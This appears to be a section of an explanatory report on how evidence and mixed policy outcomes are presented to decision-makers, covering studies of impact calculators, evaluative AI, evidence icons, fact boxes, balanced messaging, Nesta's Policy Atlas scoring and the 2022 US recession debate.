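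Oppla, a European platform for knowledge about nature-based projects, makes a similar distinction in its guidance on AI in decision analysis. It treats explaining a problem and exploring ideas as the safest uses, and assigning weights as among the riskiest. In swing weighting, an AI advisor can take a safer role by asking residents which change they would make first, checking their answers for contradictions and doing the arithmetic, while the residents supply the numbers 100, 80, 60 and 40.

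## Two decision aids tested on US officials

People find it hard to judge what a policy is worth even when its outcomes are all good or all bad. Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, tested this on 191 US federal officials from 22 agencies. Without help, the officials would pay only a little more for programmes that did far more good. Two simple aids made them respond more to the difference.

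### How much more to pay for more impact

Each official read about six hypothetical programmes, such as community care for people with Alzheimer's disease. Three details varied at random:

- **Scope:** how many people the programme reached.
- **Outcome:** whether it changed what ultimately matters, such as joining a health group, or only a step towards it, such as clicking on the group's advert. If it was only a step, the description explained how often that step led to the final outcome.
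- **Persistence:** how long the effect lasted.

The official then chose the highest cost at which they would fund the programme, from a list running from under $1,000 to $1 billion.

Toma and Bell multiplied the details together to get the programme's impact in person-years. Suppose an advert reaches 1 million people and persuades an extra 10% of them to click. One in 100 of those extra clicks produces a new member of the group, who stays for a year. The impact is 1,000,000 × 0.10 × 0.01 × 1, or 1,000 person-years.

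The researchers then calculated the elasticity, which is roughly the percentage change in an official's valuation when impact rises by 1%. An elasticity of 1 means valuations rise in proportion to impact, so an official who would pay $1 million for 1,000 person-years would pay $10 million for 10,000. With an elasticity of 0, they would pay $1 million for either. In general, multiplying the impact by ten multiplies the valuation by 10 raised to the power of the elasticity.

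Without a decision aid, the officials had an elasticity of 0.33, so they would pay about 2.1 times as much for ten times the impact. For 1,000 times the impact, the largest difference in the experiment, they would pay about ten times as much. They responded more to persistence (0.58) than to scope (0.24) or outcome (0.23).

### What the aids changed

The side-by-side aid showed two versions of one programme on the same page. One version had the highest impact, and the other was worse on one of the three details.

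Beside each cost on the list, the impact calculator showed the annual cost per person who benefited. For the advert, $1 million would come to $1,000 per person. Officials valued two programmes with each aid and two with neither, in random order.

Toma and Bell also tested the aids on 500 people chosen to represent the US public, and added a version that combined both aids.

| Group and aid | Elasticity | Increase from the aid | Valuation multiplied by, for ten times the impact |
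| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Officials, no aid | 0.33 | | 2.1 |
| Officials, side by side | 0.59 | 0.26 | 3.9 |
| Officials, calculator | 0.53 | 0.20 | 3.4 |
| Public, no aid | 0.21 | | 1.6 |
| Public, side by side | 0.46 | 0.25 | 2.9 |
| Public, calculator | 0.38 | 0.17 | 2.4 |
| Public, both aids | 0.60 | 0.39 | 4.0 |

All the increases were statistically significant, but the difference between the two aids was not significant among officials. With both aids, the public responded to impact about as strongly as officials did with one. The abstract of the version published in the *Journal of Public Economics* in 2024 gives the same elasticities without an aid and the same average increases, 0.20 for officials and 0.21 for the public.

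An elasticity below 1 isn't necessarily a mistake, because an official may value a programme partly for its political appeal or want to launch something new whatever its size. But the calculator changed officials' answers without giving them any new facts about the programme, which a fixed preference can't explain. So at least part of the problem was that the arithmetic was hard.

The aids worked mainly by lowering officials' valuations of weak programmes, and valuations of the strongest barely changed. Using an aid did not make officials more sensitive to impact when they later worked without one, so an advisor would have to provide the comparison each time. The Office of Evaluation Sciences, the government unit that ran the survey, suggests that agencies also make several funding decisions on the same day so that officials can compare the proposals (*Understanding and Improving How Policymakers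 Respond to Program Impact*, 2021).

Only 13% of the invited officials took part, and many came through their agencies' evidence teams, so other officials may be even less sensitive to impact. The World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?* notes that the survey captured something like a first impression, while real funding decisions usually get more thought.

### One unit and no trade-off

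The experiment supports doing arithmetic for the reader. It doesn't show that a machine should weigh air quality against income, because none of the programmes had a mixed result. Reaching more people and having a longer effect are both improvements, and they combine naturally into person-years. In the side-by-side pairs, one version always dominated the other, so officials never had to choose between a programme that reached more people and one that helped them for longer.

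The calculator also left the main judgement to the official. It showed that a year of benefit for one person would cost $1,000, but not whether that was worth paying. A benefit-cost ratio already includes a judgement about how much the benefit is worth in dollars.

Such a multiplication can't combine cleaner air with low-income drivers' losses in the fictional city, because that would require weighting one against the other. But an advisor could still compare those losses with a single benefit. If the charge prevented 50 injuries a year and cost low-income drivers £2 million, they would pay £40,000 for each injury prevented. Councillors could then debate whether that was too much, though they would still have to consider the effects on air quality and shops.

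Even person-years involve a value judgement, because they count one year of benefit for ten people the same as ten years for one person. Toma and Bell warn that an aid can draw attention to the wrong detail. They found weak evidence (p = 0.109) that their aids increased sensitivity to persistence most for programmes where persistence mattered less. For example, if pupils' maths gains will have vanished after five years, it matters less whether they lasted a term or a year.

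The choice of unit can also change people's opinion of a programme. In *Evidence of an Output Bias in the Judgment of Public Performance*, Van Ryzin, Grosso and Charbonneau (2021) asked 840 US adults to rate a Californian programme to prevent HIV. It cost $551,478, served 104 people and prevented an estimated 11 infections. People rated it more highly when told it cost $5,303 per person served than when told it cost $50,134 per infection prevented.

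The larger figure is more useful, because lifetime treatment for one person with AIDS cost over $250,000. Participants who also saw this treatment cost rated the programme more highly, but they still preferred it when its cost was given per person served. An advisor could therefore make a programme look better just by choosing what to divide its cost by.

### Organising information or choosing an action

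Engineers have long distinguished between automating a calculation and automating a decision. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It lists four functions, each of which designers can automate to a different degree: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out.

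In the fictional city, an AI advisor could gather the air readings and injury records, then calculate the changes and the switching weight. It would be selecting a decision if it concluded that the charge should stay, and carrying out that decision if it kept the cameras on. A city could automate nearly all the analysis and still leave the decision to its councillors.

Toma and Bell's aids are tools for analysis. If an AI system chooses the weights in a weighted sum, it has largely made the decision, even though the sum also looks like analysis.

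In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposed "evaluative AI", which gives evidence for and against each option and leaves the choice to the user. Many systems instead recommend an answer and then explain why it is right. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) gives the example of a patient with a suspicious mole. The system would rule out unlikely conditions, then list melanoma and other plausible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each.

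Miller accepts that recommendations may work better in some settings, such as when people make decisions at scale. Later work has also blurred the distinction. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (2026) proposes ranking the options by the strength of the arguments for and against them. The paper calls the ranking the system's "preferences" rather than a final decision, but a busy official might treat the top option as a recommendation.

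### Evidence for each option compared with a recommendation

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the format on 302 people, who judged whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw a model's prediction and the evidence about it. Another saw the evidence for and against each of the three prices, but no prediction.

The researchers measured evidence by comparing how common a feature is in one price band with how common it is in the others. Suppose 60% of high-priced houses are new, compared with 15% of other houses. The ratio is 4, and its natural logarithm, +1.39, is the weight of evidence for a high price. If 10% of high-priced houses have a poor kitchen, compared with 40% of others, a poor kitchen scores −1.39. A new house with a poor kitchen therefore totals zero, so the two features together are evidence neither for nor against a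 high price.

| Result | Recommendation | Evidence for each option |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreed with the model when it was right | 82% | 76% |
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 74% | 53% |
| Brier score | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Average time for the task | 17.9 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

The Brier score measures how far people's stated confidence was from the truth, so lower is better. People who saw evidence for each option scored slightly better and were much less likely to accept the model's wrong predictions, though they also rejected a few more correct ones.

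The model was wrong about half of the houses, which favoured any format that made people more sceptical. If the agreement rates in the table stayed the same, the recommendation would produce more right answers whenever the model was right more than about 76% of the time. That holds even if everyone who rejected a wrong prediction then found the right price. People would probably behave differently with a better model, but the advantage of the more sceptical format depends on how often the model is wrong.

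Evidence can mislead people too. For one house, all the evidence about a medium price supported it, and there was strong evidence against a high price. All the participants chose medium, but the correct answer was high.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) found no gain in accuracy. The 290 participants judged whether a particular theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some had no AI help, some got a recommendation in one of three forms, and some could explore evidence without a recommendation. The AI was right 70% of the time.

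Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, but people who got recommendations needed less evidence before they accepted a theme. Two people can be equally accurate and still make different mistakes. Suppose half of the sets contain the theme. One person finds it in 69% of those sets and wrongly reports it in 16% of the others. A second person finds it in 84% but wrongly reports it in 31%. Both are right 76.5% of the time, but in a setting such as a criminal investigation, the second would make about twice as many false accusations.

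Benk and Miller call this shift a "hidden bias". It isn't always harmful, because people without AI help were very cautious and would have found more real themes with a lower threshold. The shift was also small. On the researchers' scale, a plain recommendation lowered the threshold by 0.19, and evidence alone lowered it by 0.09, which was not significantly different from no help. People took 48.5 seconds per decision when exploring the evidence and 28.9 seconds with a plain recommendation.

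The case for giving evidence without a recommendation is moderately strong. This approach reduced blind agreement in one experiment and kept people's standards of evidence closer to normal in another, but it also took more time or led people to ignore some good advice.

The researchers could score people in these experiments because every house had a price and every theme was either present or absent. Researchers testing a format for mixed policy results would need other measures, such as whether councillors noticed the losses.

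### Showing the parts beside a verdict

An advisor could try to combine the benefits of both formats by giving an overall verdict alongside the separate results. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested a similar format with 240 people judging whether used cars were overpriced. Everyone saw an AI verdict based on a car's photographs and specifications together. Half also saw one verdict based only on the photographs and another based only on the specifications.

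The researchers chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time, whether or not the two separate assessments agreed. Agreement therefore did not make the verdict more likely to be correct.

| Separate assessments | Followed a correct verdict: hidden → shown | Rejected a wrong verdict: hidden → shown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreed | 70.8% → 80.0% | 37.5% → 25.0% |
| Disagreed | 68.8% → 69.4% | 46.2% → 46.7% |

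When the assessments agreed, seeing them made people more likely to follow the verdict, whether it was right or wrong, but seeing conflicting assessments had almost no effect.

This suggests that a table of separate results may not correct a misleading verdict above it, because readers may take agreement as confirmation and ignore conflict. But nobody told participants what a disagreement meant, and both assessments were of the car's price. Readers might notice losses to shops more than a disagreement about a car. An advisor should still explain in words how a conflict affects the verdict, as a conditional verdict does.

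### What local officials look for in evidence

An advisor also needs to know which details officials are likely to overlook. *What policymakers want* (Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos, 2026) reports a survey of 1,713 local government employees across the United States by the People Lab, a research group at Harvard. Respondents saw tables comparing two hypothetical programmes on 15 details and said which, if either, they would recommend. The researchers varied the details at random to measure how much each one affected the recommendations.

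| Change in the table | Change in the chance of a recommendation |
| --- | --- |
| Large effect instead of no effect | +28 percentage points |
| Favourable instead of unfavourable politics | +8.9 |
| Low instead of high cost | +5.7 |
| Fits existing processes instead of needing new ones | +5.4 |
| Statistically significant instead of insignificant result | +4.2 |
| 5,000 people in the study instead of 20 | +3.2 |
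| Randomised experiment instead of focus group | +2.2 (not significant) |

Officials cared far more about the size of an effect than about how researchers had measured it. They gave a large effect just as much weight when it came from a focus group, which can't reliably measure effects. Large effects also made officials think the study was better, which Spohn and colleagues call a halo effect.

This result can be consistent with Toma and Bell's finding that their officials responded too little to impact, because the two studies tested different things. An official can reliably prefer a programme with a large effect to one with none and still be unwilling to pay ten times as much for ten times the effect. The People Lab's officials also saw their programmes side by side, which may have made differences in effect easier to notice.

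Only 0.7% of the people Spohn and colleagues emailed took part, and 72% of the participants were Democrats or leaned Democratic. The ranking of details may differ among other officials, though the gap between effect size and the other details is very large.

Officials were also over 10 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect when the table gave the effect as a percentage change rather than in percentage points. If the share of residents injured each year falls from 0.4% to 0.3%, an advisor can truthfully call this a 25% fall or a fall of 0.1 percentage points. Giving the two rates would let readers work out both figures.

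Together, the studies suggest a danger in decision aids that address only impact. Toma and Bell told officials to assume that each programme would be carried out exactly as described, so their calculator didn't have to account for uncertainty. In real use, an aid that makes officials respond more to impact could also make them respond more to large effects from bad studies, which the People Lab's officials already trusted too much.

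An advisor could include the uncertainty in the calculation. If the health group's advert might produce from 200 to 1,800 person-years, then at $1 million each one would cost between about $560 and $5,000. An official who would pay up to $2,000 for each could then see that the programme might not be worth funding, which the single figure of $1,000 would not have shown.

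## Tables, icons and balanced messages tested on readers

*Winners and losers* reviewed summaries of policy options on subjects such as tax, health and climate change, and found little evidence about which formats readers understand. It also gave four reasons why policies are harder to summarise than personal choices, such as whether to take a drug.

A policy affects different groups in different ways. It also has several outcomes. These often come in different units, such as pounds, illnesses and exam grades, according to a leaflet from the Winton Centre, a Cambridge research group on communicating risk. Some effects take decades to appear, and forecasts of them are very uncertain. Researchers at the centre then ran several of the missing tests.

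### Icons that readers misunderstood

The UK's What Works Centres summarise research for people who make or carry out policy on subjects such as policing, schools and homelessness. Many centres publish tables with a row for each intervention and icons showing how well it works and how good the evidence is. Some had consulted designers or focus groups, but nobody had tested the icons on a large sample of readers.

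Brick and Freeman (2021), in *Communicating evidence in icons and summary formats for policymakers*, recruited 452 users of the centres and a related website, and 252 members of the public. Participants saw nine unlabelled icons and chose the meaning of each from 12 answers. Eight of the icons were already in use, and the researchers added the ninth, a row of microscopes.

| Intended meaning | Correct answers, users | Correct answers, public |
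| --- | --- | --- |
| Effectiveness (five icons) | 24% to 63% | 21% to 49% |
| Quality of evidence (three icons in use) | 9% to 14% | 1% to 8% |
| Quality of evidence (microscopes) | 63% | 58% |

Most people thought the padlock icon meant data security, when it was intended to show that the evidence for a claim was secure. None of the nine icons reached the 66.7% comprehension that the international standard for such symbols requires. Across 25 questions about the centres' displays, experienced users averaged 50.6% correct, only slightly above the public's 48.0%.

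Labels would probably have raised these scores a lot, as Brick and Freeman acknowledge. But people often look at a picture before they read the label, and some never read it.

### How people read "Effectiveness: 67%"

One question tested words as well as pictures. Conservation Evidence, a website that summarises research on conservation, gives percentages for an intervention's effectiveness, certainty and harms. Brick and Freeman showed people an example and asked what "Effectiveness: 67%" meant. The options were:

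- the intervention works 67 times out of 100
- it provides 67% of the target benefits
- there is 67% certainty that it will work
- the figure combines effectiveness, certainty and harms
- don't know.

The fourth answer is correct because experts consider all three things when they set the figure. Only 6.0% of users and 4.7% of the public chose it, though random guessing would have produced 20%. The display therefore misled people, which is worse than leaving them unsure. The most common wrong answer was that the intervention works 67 times out of 100.

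Only 63 of the 452 users came from Conservation Evidence's own mailing list, so its regular readers may understand the figure better. But the label doesn't show that a policy's "effectiveness" might fall because the studies were weak or the policy did some harm.

A blended score can also hide large differences between policies. If a website scores effectiveness, certainty and freedom from harm out of 100 and averages them, a policy with scores of 90, 90 and 21 gets 67, the same as a policy that scores 67 on all three. Anyone who reads 67 as a success rate will underestimate how well the first policy works and get no warning that it does serious harm.

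A website could explain the formula in a pop-up box, but Brick and Freeman expect that only some readers would open it and fewer still would understand it. An advisor that gives a blended score should list the score's components beside the number and shouldn't name the score after just one of them.

### What policymakers asked to see

Brick and Freeman also asked policymakers and practitioners to rank 13 kinds of information. The Winton Centre's *How effective is the UK's What Works centres' communication* describes practitioners as people delivering services on the ground. Both groups put effectiveness first and the quality of the evidence second. Policymakers next most wanted to know the financial cost, which the centres' summaries often included, and the possible harms, which they rarely included. Practitioners wanted more detail about the number and type of studies.

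Most people also wanted separate results for each outcome, such as grades and school attendance, instead of one combined score. They felt even more strongly about seeing separate results for groups such as children and adults. However, the survey had no question about whether they would accept a table that was harder to understand to get this detail, and few studies report results for each group.

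People may also not use the information they ask for. These users ranked evidence quality second, but the local officials surveyed by Spohn and colleagues gave a large effect just as much weight when it came from a focus group. The users had signed up for newsletters about evidence, so they may care about it more than most officials do. When Brick and Freeman asked the public to choose between a more effective intervention and one with better evidence, people had no clear preference overall.

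Readers' preferences moved towards the more effective intervention by 0.35 points on a five-point scale when effectiveness was in the right-hand column instead of the left. The researchers had predicted no difference, so another team should repeat the test before anyone relies on the result. If it holds up, a report's layout can favour some outcomes even when the report keeps every outcome separate.

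### Fact boxes compared with text

A fact box is a short table that shows how many people out of 100 or 1,000 have each outcome with and without a treatment. *Risk communication in tables versus text* (Brick, McDowell and Freeman, 2020) tested the format on 2,305 UK residents chosen to match the census. Half saw a fact box and half read the same facts in prose. The topic was either a flu vaccine for older adults or antibiotics for children's ear infections, and the antibiotics had mixed results.

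| Outcome | Out of 100 children on placebo | Out of 100 children on antibiotics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pain after 4 to 7 days | 11 | 9 |
| Impaired hearing after 4 to 6 weeks | 40 | 40 |
| Ruptured eardrum | 4 | 1 |
| Side effects such as vomiting or a rash | 19 | 26 |

This table shows parents that, per 100 children, antibiotics prevent about three ruptured eardrums and cause about seven more cases of side effects, without ranking these outcomes by importance.

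Participants answered 12 questions about the information while they could still see it. Those with a fact box got 79.6% right and those with text got 69.7%, a difference of just over one question. The fact box helped people at every level of education and numeracy, and participants found it more engaging. It made no significant difference to how much they trusted the information or whether they would recommend the treatment to a relative.

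About six weeks later, people answered the questions again from memory. The fact-box group got 29.8% right and the text group 27.7%, a difference of about a quarter of a question. Almost nobody in either group could recall exact numbers. When both groups saw the information again, the fact-box group scored 77.5% and the text group 65.4%. An advisor should put the table in the papers for the meeting where councillors will vote, because they will have forgotten most of a table they read a month earlier.

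Fact boxes can cause their own misunderstandings. About 8% of commenters wrote about sample size, and many thought "out of 100" meant the researchers had studied only 100 people. The numbers came from reviews that pooled larger studies. An advisor could avoid this misunderstanding by stating the size of the study next to the table.

The trial is good evidence that a table helps people find and compare outcomes. It didn't test whether they could weigh the outcomes well, and no participants saw an overall verdict. It also concerned a choice about one relative, so the outcomes weren't spread across different groups of people.

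### Whether balanced messages lose trust

*Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments that tested whether people trust a policy's supporters less when those supporters admit it has drawbacks. The main measures and analyses were registered in advance.

In each experiment, some people read a persuasive message based on official British text. Others read a version that gave benefits and risks, described the uncertainty and the quality of the evidence, and corrected likely misunderstandings. People then rated, from 1 to 7, how trustworthy the information and its unnamed producers were.

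The first experiment, in April 2021, tested messages about COVID-19 vaccines on unvaccinated adults under 50. The persuasive message described the vaccines as safe and effective. The balanced one gave results from a typical trial, the frequency of common side effects and a range for how well different vaccines worked. It also said that nobody knew how long protection lasted. The second experiment was about building a new nuclear power station.

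| Rating out of 7 | Persuasive message | Balanced message |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vaccines: information | 5.28 | 5.39 (difference not significant) |
| Vaccines: producers | 5.16 | 5.28 (difference not significant) |
| Nuclear power: information | 4.70 | 4.92 |
| Nuclear power: producers | 4.35 | 4.63 |

The balanced messages didn't reduce average trust in either experiment, and they increased it slightly in the second. Sceptics trusted them more than the persuasive messages, while readers who already favoured the vaccines or nuclear power trusted both about equally.

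People trusted the balanced message more than the persuasive one if they scored below about 5.1 on a 7-point scale of earlier views about the vaccines. This group included some who were mildly favourable. The most enthusiastic 14% trusted the persuasive message slightly more, but they trusted both a great deal. Most people in the vaccine experiment were already favourable, which may explain why the average difference in trust was so small.

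Supporters of nuclear power might still prefer the persuasive message, because people who read it were more likely to support the new power station, even though they trusted the information less. The experiment didn't measure support before people read the messages, so it can't show whether the persuasive message raised support or the balanced one lowered it. The vaccine messages made no difference to people's intention to get vaccinated.

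An advisor that wants to inform people should accept this drawback. A council's press office might not, because a report that includes the losses to shops could reduce support for the city's charge. Both persuasive messages argued for something, so the experiments don't show how people would react to one-sided criticism of a policy.

*The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* also suggests that leaving out information can backfire. Of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines, about a third said communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical. Most of these people thought important information was missing, including about harms and uncertainty. People may be poor judges of what changed their minds, but their explanation fits the experimental finding that sceptics trusted balanced messages more.

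### Overload and choosing a favourite number

The main objection to separate reports is that readers will either be confused by the numbers or pick the one that suits them. Both risks are real, but the evidence on them is mostly indirect.

The fact boxes had four outcomes for antibiotics and five for the vaccine, with two numbers for each. People could use tables of that size, even if they were poor with numbers. The trial didn't vary the number of outcomes, so it can't show how many it takes before understanding starts to fall. The officials Spohn and colleagues surveyed saw 15 details about each programme, and may have ignored some because there were too many, or because they didn't care about them.

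A policy report can quickly grow larger than a fact box. If the fictional city reported its four indicators for three income groups, with a size and a certainty rating for each, the table would have 24 entries. Brick and Freeman suggest a short summary that readers can click on for more detail. This could work for most subgroups, but many readers will never click, so an advisor should include any serious loss to one group in the summary.

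There is some evidence that existing views affect how people read. In the fact-box trial, people who already thought well of vaccines were more likely to recommend the flu vaccine (a correlation of 0.36). They also answered more questions correctly (0.22), although everyone who read about the vaccine had the same facts. Motivated reading could explain this, but so could education or a general trust in medicine.

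In experiments by Kerr and colleagues, people's earlier views predicted their trust in a message less strongly when it included both sides, though those views still mattered a lot. People who were one standard deviation more favourable to nuclear power trusted the persuasive text 0.56 standard deviations more, but the balanced text only 0.32 more. For the vaccines, the figures were 0.80 and 0.67.

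An overall verdict wouldn't prevent motivated reading either. An opponent of the city's charge who reads "the charge worked" can dismiss the whole report or find another advisor. Given a table, the same opponent may quote only the fall in shop takings, but anyone else with the table can point to the fall in injuries.

A better test, which none of these studies ran, would give supporters and opponents of a real policy the same results, presented as a table, a bare verdict or a conditional verdict. Researchers would then ask each person to describe every outcome, including the unwelcome ones.

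### Policy Atlas

Some officials already use Policy Atlas, an AI tool that has to make these choices about presentation. Nesta, a British research foundation, built it to find and summarise evidence on what works. According to Nesta's *Putting evidence at the centre of policymaking*, about 100 people in UK government departments had piloted it by September 2026, and it had supported more than 1,000 searches.

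A user describes a policy problem, and the tool searches OpenAlex, a database of academic work, and Overton, a database of policy documents. Language models screen the documents for relevance, then extract the policy issues, interventions, outcomes, effect sizes and main conclusions. The tool groups similar interventions into themes.

In interviews about an early version, Nesta found that policymakers were short of time and wanted a few main points to take into a meeting. But they also wanted to know how well a policy worked in practice, how good the evidence was and what it might cost. A single score would be quick to read, but it wouldn't show the "precise outcome" of an intervention, which one former adviser to the prime minister asked for.

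Nesta's *Using AI to generate policy blueprints* describes a version that gave each intervention two scores from 1 to 5, one for impact and one for the strength of the evidence. Users could also look at the reported outcomes and open the original documents. Two scores are better than a blend like "Effectiveness: 67%", but these two overlapped because the impact scale also measured the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect. A 1 for impact meant speculative claims and a 5 meant strong causal evidence. A policy that reliably cut traffic by 1% could therefore score 5 for impact.

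Testing led to a larger change in how the tool rates evidence. At first, a language model read each document and gave it up to five stars according to a set of criteria. Nesta's *Five lessons from building evidence-strength scoring into an AI policy tool* reports that the ratings were inconsistent and that users couldn't tell how the model had reached them.

The newer version works in steps:

1. One model checks whether the document is relevant, and another reads its title and abstract and puts it in a category, such as systematic review or expert opinion.
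2. The category determines a starting score, from one star for expert opinion to five for a systematic review.
3. Fixed rules adjust the score, for example by lowering it if a study of cause and effect had a small sample.
4. Users see the category, the score and the model's explanation for choosing the category.

Users can now disagree with a specific step. They might notice that the model has misclassified an opinion piece as a trial, or decide that a qualitative study is what they need. Nesta keeps low-rated documents in the results for that reason.

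The categories are still fairly rough. The best model chose the right category for 76.7% of 90 documents that people had labelled. A category also doesn't show how well researchers did the work. Two trials of similar size can get the same stars even if one lost half its participants, whereas GRADE reviewers would lower their rating for a badly run trial.

### When one intervention has gains and losses

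Nesta gives no rule for an intervention whose outcomes diverge. The tool extracts outcomes and effect sizes, so a user who looks at the details may find both the gains and the losses. But if the early version had given the city's charge an impact score, the model would have had to base the score on one of the four outcomes or combine them. Either way, it would have weighted the outcomes without telling the user, unless its short explanation described the weighting.

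The evidence score has a similar problem. For each theme, the newer version takes the highest score among the qualifying documents, then caps it if there are few studies or the samples are small. Suppose a large systematic review finds that congestion charges reduce air pollution, several trials support it, and one small survey finds that shops lose trade. The theme could get five stars because of the review. A user might assume that the evidence about shops is just as strong, or that five stars means congestion charges work, although a systematic review that found no benefit would also start with five stars.

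Nesta could fix this by rating the evidence for each outcome, as GRADE does, and giving each outcome its own row in a table. The tool already extracts most of the information needed. In this example, cleaner air would have five stars and lost trade might have two, so an official would know which finding needed more research.

A tool from SEI, an environmental research institute, combines even more into one score. It rates policy evaluations from 0 to 100 and sorts them into five "success tiers", but the total includes bonuses for quality. Readers could easily mistake it for a measure of success alone, as they did with the 67%.

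A small warning may help when space is short. The rating scale in Foundations' *The Policy Institute*, for programmes that aim to help children, adds an asterisk when the evidence includes mixed findings. The asterisk prompts readers to look further, but they still need to know whether the studies disagree about one outcome or the programme improves one outcome and worsens another. Policy Atlas could use a different mark for each case.

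The missing rule will matter more once the tool compares policy options and analyses value for money, as Nesta plans. *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?* (Policy Atlas and Kanders, 2026) describes pilots in which officials used the tool on live questions for several weeks. The team collected usage data, messages and short interviews, which can show whether officials like the tool but not whether they understand its scores. A simple test of this would be to show officials a five-star theme with one clear gain and one clear loss, then ask whether the policy worked.

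## Forecasters and the US recession question of 2022

In the summer of 2022, journalists and politicians wanted economists to say whether the United States was in a recession. Output had apparently fallen for two quarters in a row, but employers were hiring quickly. The committee whose recession dates most economists accept did not give a verdict, although some commentators did so immediately.

### Two falls, one of which disappeared

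The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) estimates US gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces. It adjusts the figures for inflation and reports each quarter's growth as an annual rate, which is how much output would change over a year at the same pace. A rate of −0.9% therefore means that output fell by about 0.2% during the quarter.

In April, BEA's *Gross Domestic Product, First Quarter 2022 (Advance Estimate)* (2022) estimated first-quarter growth at −1.4%. By 28 July, BEA had revised that figure to −1.6%, and its *Gross Domestic Product, Second Quarter 2022 (Advance Estimate)* (2022) reported a second fall, of 0.9%. The later figures in the table come from *Real Gross Domestic Product*, a series on FRED, the St. Louis Federal Reserve's data website.

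| Date of the figures | First quarter of 2022 | Second quarter of 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2022 | −1.4% | not yet published |
| July 2022 | −1.6% | −0.9% |
| October 2024 | −1.0% | +0.3% |
| January 2026 | −1.0% | +0.6% |

The estimate for the second quarter of 2022 changed sign in September 2024, after BEA had received tax returns and annual business surveys that didn't exist in 2022. That quarter was the only one of 20 to change direction, according to BEA's *2024 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2024). BEA's *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026) describes another update, scheduled for September 2026, that reaches back to 2021, so even the January figures may not be final.

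The 2024 revision was 0.9 percentage points, compared with an average of 0.3, but it changed the estimate of output in that quarter by only about 0.2%. It mattered so much because people were watching whether growth was positive or negative.

BEA also estimates output by adding up incomes, which should give the same total as GDP because one person's spending is another's income. In August 2022, BEA estimated that second-quarter output had grown at 1.4% measured by income and shrunk at 0.6% measured by GDP, an average of +0.4%. A month later, BEA (2022) cut the income figure to 0.1%, which moved the average to −0.3%. Anyone giving only the average would have reported slight growth and then slight decline, without telling readers that the two measures differed.

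The job figures were much stronger. The White House (2022) noted that employers had added 1.1 million jobs in the second quarter and that unemployment had stayed at 3.6% for four months. It blamed the first quarter's fall in GDP on inventories and trade, since consumer spending and fixed investment together had grown at a 3.0% rate. The White House had an obvious interest in avoiding the word "recession", though it admitted that people's real income, excluding government payments, had been flat. In August, Equitable Growth's *Is the U.S. economy in a recession* (2022) reported that employers had added another 528,000 jobs in July.

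### How the NBER dates a recession

The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private non-profit organisation, has a committee of economists that dates the peaks and troughs of the US economy. A recession runs from a peak to the next trough. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* defines a recession as a significant decline in activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months.

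A decline must meet all three criteria (depth, spread and duration) to some degree, but an extreme result on one can partly make up for a weak one on another. The 2020 recession lasted only two months, but the committee counted it because the fall was so deep and widespread. This is like a weighted sum with a minimum score on each criterion, except that the committee doesn't publish weights or minimums.

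Committee members look mainly at six monthly indicators:

- real personal income, excluding government payments
- the number of jobs on employers' payrolls
- employment as measured by a survey of households
- real consumer spending
- manufacturing and trade sales, adjusted for prices
- industrial production.

The committee has no fixed rule for choosing or weighting indicators. It normally places little weight on new claims for unemployment benefit, because the monthly employment figures are more reliable. But the March 2020 employment surveys covered the middle of the month, before the worst job losses, so the committee used the claims to see what happened afterwards. It dated an earlier trough to June 2009 based on other indicators, although the number of payroll jobs kept falling for another eight months.

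This flexibility lets the committee use good evidence that a formula would have left out, but nobody else can calculate how much weaker incomes would have had to be in 2022 to outweigh the growth in jobs. The Congressional Research Service's *Is the U.S. Economy in a Recession?* reported in August 2022 that economists and policymakers disagreed about what the committee would eventually decide.

The committee also waits until it has no doubt that a peak or trough occurred, and until the statistical agencies have made their standard revisions.

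| Peak | Committee announced the peak | Delay in months | Trough |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 1980 | June 1980 | 5 | July 1980 |
| July 1981 | January 1982 | 6 | November 1982 |
| July 1990 | April 1991 | 9 | March 1991 |
| March 2001 | November 2001 | 8 | November 2001 |
| December 2007 | December 2008 | 12 | June 2009 |
| February 2020 | June 2020 | 4 | April 2020 |

The recessions that began in 1990 and 2020 had already ended when the committee announced their start. The committee took even longer to announce troughs, from 8 to 21 months. In return for these delays, it has not had to change any date it has announced since its creation in 1978.

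As of October 2025, the NBER's list of business cycle peaks and troughs had no peak after February 2020, so by its dating there was no recession in 2022. The NBER's committee announces only these turning points, so people waiting for it to rule out a recession could not know when to expect an answer.

### Quick verdicts from one measure

Many people use a simpler rule that defines a recession as two consecutive quarters of falling GDP. Almost all advanced countries other than the United States and Japan use it, according to the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard. Under this rule, the United States counted as in recession once BEA published its figures on 28 July 2022.

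The two-quarter rule usually agrees with the NBER, but it can miss a recession or indicate one that didn't happen. It missed the 2001 recession, which did not include two consecutive quarters of falling GDP. The rule also doesn't account for how much GDP falls.

The Sahm rule, named after the economist Claudia Sahm, uses only the unemployment rate. Sahm, in *Real-time Sahm Rule Recession Indicator*, defines it in three steps:

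1. Average the unemployment rate over the latest three months.
2. Find the lowest such average in the previous 12 months.
3. Subtract the second figure from the first. A result of 0.50 percentage points or more signals the start of a recession.

If unemployment has averaged 4.2% over the past three months and the lowest such average in the previous year was 3.6%, the Sahm indicator is 0.6 and the rule signals a recession. In July 2022, the indicator was zero, so the two quick rules gave opposite results, and the Sahm rule turned out to be right.

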